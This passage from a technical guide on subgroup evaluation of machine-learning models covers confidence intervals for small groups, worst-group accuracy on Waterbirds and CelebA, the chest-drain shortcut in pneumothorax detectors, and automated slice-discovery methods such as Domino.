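Crossing several attributes quickly produces groups with very few test inputs. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It has 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only six Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 groups formed by gender, age and ethnicity, eight have fewer than ten patients. Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into "other", which can hide the failure they are looking for. It is better to list them as too small to measure, or to collect more test inputs for them.

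For the interval, the Wilson formula works well in small groups. If a model gets a share p of n inputs right, the interval runs between the two values of

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Roughly speaking, it contains every true accuracy that the observed score doesn't rule out.

| Right answers | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
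| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 74% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 360 of 400 | 90% | 87% to 93% |
| 0 of 30 | 0% | 0% to 11% |

The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), doesn't work here. For 27 of 30 it extends past 100%, and for 0 of 30 it has zero width, which wrongly implies that thirty inputs are enough to determine the rate exactly. Both formulas assume that the inputs are independent, so ten X-rays of one patient shouldn't count as ten independent inputs.

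The rows with 30 inputs show models 2 and 1 on the cue-conflicting inputs in regime B from the earlier example. Their intervals are far apart, but a model that got 22 of the 30 right would have an interval of 56% to 86%, which overlaps model 2's.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Worst-group accuracy became a standard measure in research on shortcuts after *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reported it for three datasets. The researchers made one of these datasets, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The smallest of the four groups formed by bird type and background is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training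 pictures.

The second dataset was CelebA, with hair colour as the label and sex as the cue. About 94% of the blond people in its training pictures are women, and the smallest group is the 1,387 blond men.

The researchers trained a common image network, ResNet-50, in the ordinary way but with three different settings.

| Training | Waterbirds average | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA average | CelebA worst group |
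|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Stopped after one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |

On Waterbirds, the models' average accuracies differ by less than four points, but their worst-group accuracies differ by more than fifty. On CelebA, the model with the highest average accuracy does not have the highest worst-group accuracy. With standard training, accuracy on the training pictures was at least 99.9% in every group, so an evaluator who skipped step 4 would have missed the gaps between groups.

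The averages hide so much because the researchers weighted each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land therefore count for 1.2% of the average, and the two cue-conflicting groups together count for about 5%. The test set itself has equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water, which let the researchers measure the rare groups more precisely.

In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) measure the strength of such a correlation by dividing a cue's frequency within a class by its frequency overall. In the Waterbirds training set, water is the background in about 26% of all pictures but 95% of those with waterbirds, a ratio of about 3.7. The researchers trained many classifiers, each on a selected tenth of the data, and again found that classifiers with similar average accuracy could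 have very different worst-group accuracy.

### Recent models

Many current systems build on models trained on huge collections of images and captions. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested two such models, CLIP and SigLIP 2, on Waterbirds. In the "zero-shot" rows below, the model matched each picture to a written description without training on Waterbirds. In the other rows, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal description of each picture.

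| Model and use | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 74.5% | 51.3% |
| SigLIP 2, zero-shot | 72.4% | 50.9% |
| CLIP, trained with a 95% correlation | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| SigLIP 2, trained with a 95% correlation | 83.6% | 67.4% |
| CLIP, trained with a 100% correlation | 62.4% | 24.5% |
| SigLIP 2, trained with a 100% correlation | 63.2% | 21.9% |

These averages are lower than Sagawa and colleagues' partly because the four groups count equally. The last four rows are good evidence of reliance on the background, since the fall from 61.6% to 24.5% came from changing only the correlation in the training pictures. The zero-shot rows are weaker evidence, because a model that generally favours one of the two answers would also have low worst-group accuracy. Zaazou and Thomas's training method raised worst-group accuracy above 90% for both models, even with a perfect correlation.

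Models that reason in words before they answer show the same pattern. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on Waterbirds. All four scored between 93.2% and 94.4% on pictures where the cue agreed with the label, but between 56.7% (Intern-S1-mini) and 80.7% (GLM-4.1V) on pictures where it conflicted. If the two kinds of picture were weighted as in the original training set, all four overall scores would fall between 91.4% and 93.7%. A model's score on each kind of picture combines two of the four groups, so its score on the worst group may be lower still.

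Waterbirds is artificial and covers only one cue. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee et al., 2025) collected 124 cues from ordinary questions about images, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene, and tested 15 models, including the leading ones of early 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 85.5% on ordinary questions but 50.0% on pictures with a misleading cue, where guessing would give 40.7%. Every model scored at least 30 points lower on the pictures with a misleading cue than on ordinary questions.

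These gaps don't measure how often cues mislead models in practice, because the researchers started from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and kept only those where a cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. Part of the gap may also come from differences in difficulty, since the ordinary questions were different ones and used real photographs, while the pictures with cues were synthetic.

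### The worst of many groups

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest score among the groups, so when there are many groups with noisy scores, it will be low even if the model is equally accurate in all of them. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in every group and each group has 30 inputs, the lowest of many group scores will usually be well below 90% by chance.

| Number of groups | Average score of the worst group | Chance that some group scores 80% or less |
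|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 7% |
| 5 | 83% | 32% |
| 20 | 79% | 78% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |

Splitting the same test set into smaller groups nearly always lowers the worst-group accuracy, so evaluators can't fairly compare the result with a figure based on fewer groups.

The usual remedy is to widen the intervals. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of groups, so with 20 groups each interval needs 99.75% confidence instead of 95%, and z rises from 1.96 to 3.02. Suppose the model gets 23 of 30 right, or 77%, in the worst of the 20 groups. The ordinary interval is 59% to 88%, which would wrongly suggest that the model does worse there than its usual 90%. The corrected interval is 49% to 92%, which includes 90%. If the model got none of the 30 right, the corrected interval would be 0% to 23%, still far below 90%.

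With hundreds of groups, the Bonferroni correction is so strict that it will miss moderate failures. An evaluator can instead control the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, for example with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The evaluator can also find the worst group on one half of the test set and score it on the other half. This removes the bias from picking the lowest score, but leaves only half the data for each step.

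The same problem affects any summary of how much groups differ. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined measures such as the gap between the best and worst group and found that many of them overstate the true differences, most of all when some groups are small. For the variance, they derive the size of the error:

expected variance of the observed scores = variance of the true accuracies + average sampling variance

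In the example above, the true accuracies don't vary, but the observed scores would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. Subtracting the average sampling variance corrects the estimate. Ordinary bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test data many times, don't solve the problem because each resampling adds more noise. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract a second term for that noise. On a standard dataset of American incomes, the uncorrected measures indicated significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not.

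Evaluators can also *pool* information by moving each group's score towards the overall score:

estimate = w × (group's score) + (1 − w) × (overall score), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true accuracies and σ² is the sampling variance of this group's score. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, w is about 0.45 for a group of 30 inputs. If the overall score is 90%, a group score of 77% then becomes 84%. For a group of 1,000, w would be 0.97 and the score would barely change. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from identical late-stage clinical trials that such estimates can predict better than raw subgroup results.

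Herlihy and colleagues pool data across groups by fitting a regression that predicts each group's score from its attributes. An estimate for Hispanic women over 80 therefore also draws on data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. In their tests, this was considerably more accurate than scoring each group alone, especially for small groups.

Pooling can hide a failure caused by a shortcut, because it treats an unusual group's score as probably a fluke. With the same τ of 5 points, a group with 0 of 30 right would get an estimate of 49%. If the evaluator estimated τ from 20 groups that included this one, τ would be much larger and the estimate would be about 6%. A regression that only adds up the effects of attributes can do worse. In the earlier example, model 1 scored 95% on both cue-agreeing and cue-conflicting inputs in A, and 100% on cue-agreeing inputs in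 B. From those three scores, such a regression would predict 100% on cue-conflicting inputs in B, where the true score was zero. Herlihy and colleagues' regression includes terms for every combination of attributes, so it can represent such a failure, but a strong penalty on those terms would still make the failure look smaller. Evaluators should report the raw counts next to any pooled estimate.

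### When a gap is not a fault

A gap in accuracy that is too large to be chance can have several causes. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary network on intensive-care records. Its accuracy was 80.0% on average but 72.1% in the worst group defined by race and gender. A shortcut could cause such a gap, but so could a shortage of training examples or a group of patients whose outcomes are harder to predict.

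Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, develop the last possibility into a general objection. They show that even the best possible predictor, which outputs the true probability of each answer given the input, will generally score differently in groups whose data differ. They also distinguish several ways in which the data can differ.

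Under *covariate shift*, the groups have different mixes of inputs, but a given input is equally likely to have a particular label in every group. Suppose the best possible predictor is right on 95% of sharp X-rays and 60% of blurred ones. At hospital 1, 80% of the X-rays are sharp, and at hospital 2 only 30% are. The predictor then scores 88% at hospital 1 and 70.5% at hospital 2, although no other predictor could do better at either hospital.

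Pfohl and colleagues correct for this with a *weighted comparison*. They pool the inputs from all groups, weight them to match one group's mix, and compare the weighted score with that group's actual score. If the hospitals are the same size, the pooled score is about 79%, which makes hospital 2 look bad. Weighting the pooled X-rays to 30% sharp and 70% blurred gives a score of 70.5%, the same as hospital 2's actual score.

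Under *label shift*, the groups differ in how common each answer is, but the inputs for a given answer look the same in every group. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of sick patients and correctly clears 80% of healthy ones. At a clinic where half the patients are sick, its accuracy is 85%, and 82% of the patients it flags are sick. At a clinic where 10% are sick, its accuracy is 81%, and only 33% of flagged patients are sick. Step 2 of the procedure already corrects for this by comparing sick patients with sick patients and healthy with healthy.

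Which comparison is fair depends on what differs between the groups.

| What differs between the groups | Comparison in which the gap should disappear |
|---|---|
| The mix of inputs (covariate shift) | Same mix of inputs, if the model doesn't use group membership or is the best possible predictor |
| How common each answer is (label shift) | Same right answer, if the model doesn't use group membership |
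| What a given input implies about the answer | Same predicted risk, if the model is the best possible for each group |

The evaluator must therefore state a causal assumption, such as that the hospitals differ only in their equipment. A *conditional independence test* can check part of this assumption by testing whether group membership still gives information about the model's scores and the right answers after accounting for the chosen variable. In practice, the evaluator tests whether the difference left after weighting is zero. Pfohl and colleagues ran such tests on American census data and found that differences between ethnic groups in the input data explained much of the performance gap in predicting income, but generally not the gap in predicting public health insurance. For insurance, adding ethnicity to the inputs also improved the predictions for nearly all groups.

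Equal scores can also hide a fault. A model that scored 70.5% at both hospitals would still be 17.5 points below what is possible at hospital 1. Selection can hide a fault too. If the chance that a patient's record enters the dataset depends on both the outcome and the group, a model can fit the records perfectly but misjudge the risk in the whole population. Test data collected in the same way would not reveal the error.

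Weighting can hide the shortcuts an evaluator is looking for. Pfohl and colleagues point out that, under covariate shift, a very bad model that doesn't use group membership passes the comparison as easily as the best one. A model that follows a cue gives the same answer to the same input in every group, so matching the groups on the entire input, including the cue, removes the gap that would have revealed the shortcut. An evaluator should match on features that make an input hard for legitimate reasons, such as blur, and leave out the suspected cue.

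The objection mostly does not apply to Waterbirds. Because the researchers added the backgrounds themselves, waterbirds on land should be no harder to recognise than those on water, except where a forest makes a bird less visible. Nobody assigned hair colour or sex in CelebA, so blond men may differ from blond women in other ways, such as having shorter hair or more doubtful labels. Part of the gap could therefore remain even for a model that used only hair.

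### Groups that contain both regimes

Evaluators tend to group inputs by attributes already in the records, such as sex, hospital or topic. These attributes may not separate the inputs on which a model uses one mechanism from those on which it uses another. Suppose the inputs of model 1, which follows the cue only in regime B, come from two hospitals with the same mix of regimes. If evaluators group the inputs by both hospital and cue, the model scores 66.5% on cue-conflicting inputs at each hospital. This is the same as for the whole test, and it understates how much the model relies on the cue in regime B.

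If regime A makes up 80% of the inputs at one hospital and 60% at the other, the overall scores are 94% and 93%, while the scores on cue-conflicting inputs are 76% and 57%. The 19-point gap is a real clue, but the evaluator could easily mistake it for a problem with the second hospital's equipment or patients. To find the boundary between regimes, the evaluator must either have an attribute that affects whether the model can use the intended mechanism or search for failing groups without labels.

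Leaving certain groups off the list also limits what retraining can achieve. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any division of a population into groups contains at least one whose omission has one of two results. Either ordinary training already does as well on the listed groups as training designed to protect the worst-performing one, or that protective training can leave the omitted group worse off than ordinary training would. The theorem does not imply that every omission does harm.

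Accuracy on a correctly chosen group can't show whether a model relies on a cue if that cue agrees with the answer throughout the group. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) describes a test of a Waterbirds model on 1,000 pictures, first whole and then with the regions that the model used for classification blanked out, leaving mostly background. In two of the four groups, accuracy was 97.6% and 98.2% on the whole pictures and still 90.6% and 97.3% on the blanked ones. In the other two, it fell from 70.5% and 77.0% to 30.3% and 34.5%. Parts of the birds may have remained in the blanked pictures, because the researchers removed only the regions the model had selected. But the low scores in the last two groups suggest that the model mostly followed the background when it had little else, and in the first two groups that was enough to score over 90%.

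## Hidden groups in medical imaging datasets

Medical datasets often record only the diagnosis, although X-rays of patients with the same diagnosis can look very different. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who coined the term "hidden stratification", compared three ways of finding the unlabelled groups within a diagnosis. They published a short version in 2019 and a fuller one at a conference in 2020.

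### Three ways to look for groups

In *schema completion*, experts decide before the test which subclasses matter and label the test images accordingly. Everyone then works from the same definitions, which a professional body could set for a whole field. But the list includes only the subclasses its writers thought of, labelling all of them may take too long, and a new treatment can make the list out of date.

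In *error auditing*, an expert reads the model's mistakes and looks for a kind of image that is more common among them than elsewhere. This takes less work and can reveal groups that nobody expected. But it depends on the auditor noticing the pattern, and a rare group may produce too few mistakes to notice. An auditor who reads only mistakes can also overlook a shortcut that gives right answers on the test set.

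In *algorithmic measurement*, a program sorts the images into clusters and the evaluator checks whether any cluster has an unusually high error rate. The result depends less on one person's judgment. But the program can find a group only if the features it uses separate that group from the rest, and a person still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

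The study's best-known result came from auditing a model's errors in detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The model was a DenseNet-121, a common image network, trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, and the team scored the model separately on cases with and without them.

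| Patients with pneumothorax | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease that it clears.

A drain is evidence that a doctor has already found the pneumothorax. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, and treatment greatly reduces the risk, so the model was weakest on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. A regulator who saw only the overall AUC of 0.87 would not have known about this weakness.

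Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report that 80% of the positive test cases had a drain, which doesn't fit their other figures. If they compared both groups with the same negatives, Kallus and Zhou's rule gives an overall AUC of 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.906, rather than the reported 0.87. Different negatives for each group could explain the mismatch, because the rule may not hold in that case, but the team doesn't state in either version of the paper how it chose the negatives.

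A simpler explanation is that the negatives were the same but fewer than 80% of the positives had drains. The AUCs then imply that 59% of the positives had drains. The sensitivities imply 64%, since using the same negatives also means using the same threshold. Allowing for rounding, any share between 57% and 65% fits both sets of figures, and 80% fits neither. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, list 1,692 positives with a drain and 973 without in a CXR14 test set. That is 63%, which falls within this range, though their test set and drain labels may differ from the original ones.

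The 80% figure may come from an earlier, much smaller sample. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, reviewed 50 CXR14 images labelled as pneumothorax and found drains in 80% of them.

If 63% of positive cases had a drain, patients without one would make up 37% of the positive cases but about 90% of the misses at 50% specificity, a contrast that an auditor can spot.

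### Four possible causes

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that a model can score low on a group because the group is rare, its labels are less accurate, its features are faint, or it lacks a cue that the model relies on elsewhere. Only the last of these four causes involves a shortcut.

The researchers tested the effects of rarity and label errors directly on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small images in 20 classes, each with five subclasses. They trained the network to predict only the classes. When they removed three quarters of the mountain images from training, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 71%, while accuracy on the whole class fell only from 87% to 82%. When they instead mislabeled a quarter of the mountain images, the two figures fell to 73% and 82%. Either problem can therefore lower accuracy on a subclass much more than on its class, even without a shortcut cue.

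The hip-fracture results are harder to assign to one cause. A model trained on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital had an overall AUC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 0.981. Its sensitivity was only 0.900 on subtle fractures and 0.911 on cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Both drops in sensitivity were statistically significant, but the differences in AUC were not. The 643 fractures included only 38 subtle and 81 cervical ones, of which the model missed roughly four and seven, respectively.

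Rarity alone doesn't explain these figures well. Subtrochanteric fractures, the rarest type by location, had only 29 cases, yet sensitivity for them was 0.957. Subtle fractures were both rare and faint, so their low score could be due to either or both. The cervical group may also have contained many subtle fractures, but the researchers didn't report the overlap.

The third dataset, MURA, contains X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders that radiologists labelled only as normal or abnormal. A radiologist later relabelled 714 of them by type of abnormality, and the researchers used these to test a model trained on the original labels.

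| Abnormality | Share of abnormal cases | Originally labelled abnormal | Sensitivity at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 30% | 92% | 89% |
| Metal implant | 11% | 85% | 100% |
| Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 60% | 80% |

The AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for implants and 0.76 for joint disease. Rarity can't explain this gap, because the model did worst on the most common of these abnormalities and best on the rarest. Joint disease had poor labels and faint features, so either could be the cause. The implants were rarer and less accurately labelled than the fractures, yet the model detected them better, probably because metal is easy to see on an X-ray.

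An implant counts as an abnormality in MURA, so a model that relies on the metal is using the intended mechanism. A chest drain is also conspicuous, but its presence doesn't make the label "pneumothorax" correct.

Groups in a dataset also overlap, so scoring each attribute separately can link a failure to the wrong group. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined a model that classifies small regions of mammograms, and accounted for the relationships among breast density, race, age and imaging findings. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, still raised the risk of a missed abnormality. Density and race were not significantly associated with misses, although density did affect false alarms.

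### What clustering found

For algorithmic measurement, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, a standard method that divides items into k clusters of similar ones. They clustered the images of one class at a time, using the features that the network computes just before its answer, and tried k from 2 to 5. For each k, they picked the two clusters, each with more than 100 images, whose error rates differed most. They then kept the pair whose centres were furthest apart.

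| Hidden group | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Reported share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with a drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| MURA, metal implant | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| MURA, joint disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

The method worked well for drains. A radiologist who looked through the two pneumothorax clusters would probably have noticed the difference. It failed on MURA because the two clusters contained nearly the same shares of implants and of joint disease, even though the model's accuracy on these groups differed greatly. Joint disease was also much rarer in both clusters than in the class as a whole, so most images showing it must have been in clusters that the method discarded.

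The researchers already knew which groups to check for, so even their success with drains doesn't show that an evaluator who had never heard of the problem would have found it. Some clusters may not correspond to anything a radiologist would name. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped X-rays by their mix of coarse and fine detail and found that AUC varied more between these clusters than between random ones.

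### Repeating the drain comparison

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with a clearer choice of negatives. They trained models on CheXpert, another large collection of chest X-rays, and built three tests, each with 300 negatives without drains and 300 positives. All of the positives had drains in the first test, none in the second and half in the third.

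| Test images | All positives with drains | Half with drains | None with drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| CXR14 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The AUC for the mixed test was close to the midpoint of the other two, as Kallus and Zhou's rule predicts. The gap was larger on CXR14, which the models had not seen in training.

Newer models show a similar gap. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models that had learned from X-rays paired with text and could classify images without further training. Five did better on pneumothorax with drains than without them, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted area under the precision–recall curve, a measure suited to rare diseases. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, showed no such gap, but this is not reassuring because it was no better than guessing at pneumothorax on a different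 dataset.

Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal features of MedCLIP, one of those six models, and found a much smaller gap. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But they appear to have divided the negatives by drain too, which leaves out pairs in which only one patient has a drain. The shortcut would do the most damage in those pairs when the patient with the drain is the one without pneumothorax. The drain labels were also unreliable. The researchers looked at five images without pneumothorax and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain".

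The best counterexample is a commercial model, Annalise CXR. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, report an AUC of 0.981 for ordinary pneumothorax in all patients and 0.986 in patients without drains. They too excluded negatives with drains from the second figure, so it can't rule out false alarms caused by drains. But a model that relied entirely on drains would score 0.5 among patients without them, so this model can clearly recognise a pneumothorax without that cue.

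Seah and colleagues credit the model's training on 124 findings, including drains. They note that AUC fell most, to 0.968, for patients who were not upright, the only group that the training labels didn't cover. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because a pneumothorax is also harder to see in such patients. Most of the researchers worked for the company that makes the model, but one co-author, Oakden-Rayner, declared no such interest. The test included only 65 ordinary pneumothoraces without a drain, and its images came from the same population as the training images.

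### Other explanations for the gap

Label errors could account for much of the original gap. In the 50 images that Oakden-Rayner reviewed, the pneumothorax label was right 90% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when there was no drain. (The conference paper gives 0.90 and 0.60 as positive predictive values for the groups with and without drains, so those figures probably describe the labels and not the model.)

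Suppose that 40% of the test positives without drains really had no pneumothorax, and that the model ranked them like any other negatives, with an AUC of 0.5. If it ranked the genuine cases as well as those with drains, at 0.94, the AUC for the group would be

0.6 × 0.94 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.764

This is almost exactly the reported 0.77, without assuming any shortcut. But the 60% is very uncertain because it comes from only about ten images (95% Wilson interval: 31% to 83%). At 83%, the AUC would be about 0.87, and label errors would explain less than half of the gap.

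The same review found that in many of the images with drains, the lung no longer looked collapsed, presumably because the treatment had worked. A model that ranks such images far above the negatives must be using something other than the collapse, most likely the drain.

The gap may also arise because untreated pneumothoraces are harder to detect. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concede that radiologists often miss small ones, which may have exaggerated the gap. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, allowed for size by comparing only the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces in another dataset. They trained a simple classifier on the fixed internal features of each of eight large pretrained models, six medical and two general. Sensitivity was 0.84 to 0.97 on images with a drain, but only 0.44 to 0.58 on images without one. When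 they also adjusted the models themselves, the best sensitivity without a drain rose to 0.72, but most of the others stayed below 0.6.

Li and colleagues go too far in describing the low figures as no better than guessing. A sensitivity of 0.5 matches guessing only if the model also flags half of the healthy patients, and they don't report that rate for these groups. Only 138 of the small pneumothoraces had no drain, so the figures for individual models are also imprecise.

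A second task makes difficulty a less likely explanation for the original gap. The models also had to outline the pneumothorax, and after adjustment all eight did slightly better on images without a drain. If those pneumothoraces had been much harder to see, they should have been harder to outline too. However, the outlines were poor in both groups, so the task may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference in difficulty. Label errors are also less likely to explain the gap in outlining than the original one, because each positive image came with an outline of the pneumothorax.

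Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, accept that models use drains but interpret the gap differently. If 75% of the training patients with drains have a pneumothorax and only 25% of those without, a model that estimates risk accurately on such data should give patients with drains higher scores. The fault then lies partly in carrying these different starting risks over to patients for whom they don't hold. To remove the difference, an evaluator can convert each score to odds, the probability divided by one minus the probability, and adjust them:

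new odds = old odds × (common odds of disease) / (odds of disease in the patient's group)

A healthy patient with a drain might score 0.6, and an ill patient without one 0.4. With common odds of 1, the scores become 0.33 and 0.67, so the ill patient now ranks higher. The order of patients within each group doesn't change.

Kina and Petersen trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert images in which drains usually went with pneumothorax. On test images where only the patients with pneumothorax had drains, its AUC was 0.995. The AUC fell to 0.226 when only the patients without pneumothorax had drains. This is far below the 0.5 expected from random scores, because the model usually ranked healthy patients with drains above ill patients without them. After the researchers recalibrated the scores separately for patients with and without drains, both AUCs were 0.73. The model had therefore also learned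 something about the lungs, but its scores depended mostly on the drain.

The experiment is strong evidence that a model can rely heavily on drains, but it doesn't measure how much the original model relied on them. The training data were selected to contain the correlation, the test had only 100 images, and the drain labels came from another classifier. The correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, so it can't help with a cue that nobody has identified.

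## Searching for failing groups automatically

When nobody can say in advance which groups matter, a program can search for them. *Slice discovery* algorithms look through a test set for inputs that resemble one another and that a model often gets wrong. They need no group labels. A full search has four steps:

1. Embed. Turn each input into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that similar inputs get similar lists.
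2. Cluster. Group the inputs by their embeddings and by the model's mistakes.
3. Describe. Work out what the inputs in a cluster have in common.
4. Confirm. Measure the model's accuracy on fresh inputs that fit the description.

Most algorithms carry out the first two or three steps and leave the last one to the user. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered medical images in 2019, they used error rates only to choose among the finished clusters. Many newer algorithms also use the model's mistakes to help group the inputs.

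### Domino step by step

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that covers the first three steps. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works on a commercial model whose internals are secret.

For photographs, Domino takes its embeddings from CLIP, which places pictures and phrases in the same space, so a picture of a snowy road lies close to the words "a snowy road". For X-rays and brain recordings, it uses similar models trained on medical data paired with doctors' reports.

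Domino then fits a *mixture model*, which assumes that every input comes from one of several clusters. Each cluster has a size, a typical embedding with some spread around it, a probability for each right answer, and a probability for each answer the model might give. The program looks for the clusters that make this sum as large as possible:

Σ_i log Σ_j P(cluster j) × P(z_i | j) × P(y_i | j)^γ × P(ŷ_i | j)^γ

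Here z_i is the embedding of input i, y_i is the right answer and ŷ_i is the model's answer. The program alternates between calculating how likely each input is to belong to each cluster and using those probabilities to update the clusters.

The setting γ controls how much the model's mistakes affect the clustering. Suppose that 95% of the patients in each of two X-ray clusters are ill, and that the model flags 95% of the patients in the first cluster but only 10% in the second. For an ill patient whom the model missed, the last two factors multiply to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 in the first cluster and 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 in the second. The second product is 18 times the first, so with γ = 1 the X-ray goes to the second cluster unless its appearance and the cluster sizes favour the first by more than 18 to 1. With γ = 2 that threshold rises to 324 to 1, and with γ = 0 the mistakes have no effect.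 With a high γ, each cluster contains one kind of mistake, but its members may have little else in common.

To describe a cluster, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. The difference should reflect what distinguishes the cluster from the rest of that class. Domino compares this difference with thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest match.

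The mixture model can also assign new inputs to the clusters, but an evaluator who wants to confirm a cluster should do this without using the evaluated model's answers. Otherwise, inputs will be assigned to the high-error cluster because the model got them wrong, and the cluster's error rate will be high again even if its members share nothing else.

### Other algorithms

GEORGE, the algorithm in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), clusters the examples in each class by the tested model's internal features, then trains a new model to do well on the worst cluster. This raised accuracy on the worst true subclass by up to 22 points without subclass labels. On CelebA, it fell far short of training with the true subclass labels, but nearly matched it when the researchers clustered embeddings from a separate pretrained network.

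PlaneSpot, from *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), reduces the model's features to two dimensions, then clusters inputs using those dimensions and the model's confidence. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) groups inputs by how the training examples influenced the model's answers on them. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) describe Spotlight, which looks for dense regions of the embedding space where the model's loss is high, and HiBug2, which generates readable attributes and then scores the model on combinations of them.

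### How often they find planted groups

Testing such algorithms requires models with known weaknesses. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, each with at least one known group on which a model did badly. They created the weaknesses by making a subclass rare, by mislabelling part of it, or by correlating a cue with the right answer. Domino found these groups in 36% of the cases, while earlier algorithms found them in at most 23%.

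For photographs with a planted cue, Domino's mixture model did worse than a baseline that only sorted inputs by the right answer and the model's answer. This may be because the sorting separates out the mistakes, which already contain a high share of cue-conflicting inputs. For Model 1, the constructed model that follows the cue in regime B, only 10% of test inputs are cue-conflicting, but 52% of expected mistakes are (33.5 of 65).

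Konforti and colleagues ran several algorithms on ordinary image classifiers with two known weak groups in each dataset. In the table, the first figure is the share of a cluster's ten most typical inputs that belong to the matching weak group. The second is the same share for all inputs in the cluster.

| Algorithm | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 53% / 5% | 61% / 49% | 75% / 58% | 44% / 14% |
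| GEORGE | 34% / 15% | 55% / 20% | 64% / 26% | 33% / 23% |
| HiBug2 | 25% / 25% | 60% / 58% | 40% / 34% | 55% / 55% |
| Spotlight | 5% / 5% | 25% / 10% | 7% / 11% | 0% / 1% |
| k-means | 5% / 5% | 20% / 20% | 12% / 13% | 5% / 5% |

MetaShift contains cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. In MNIST-Sum the task is to add two handwritten digits.

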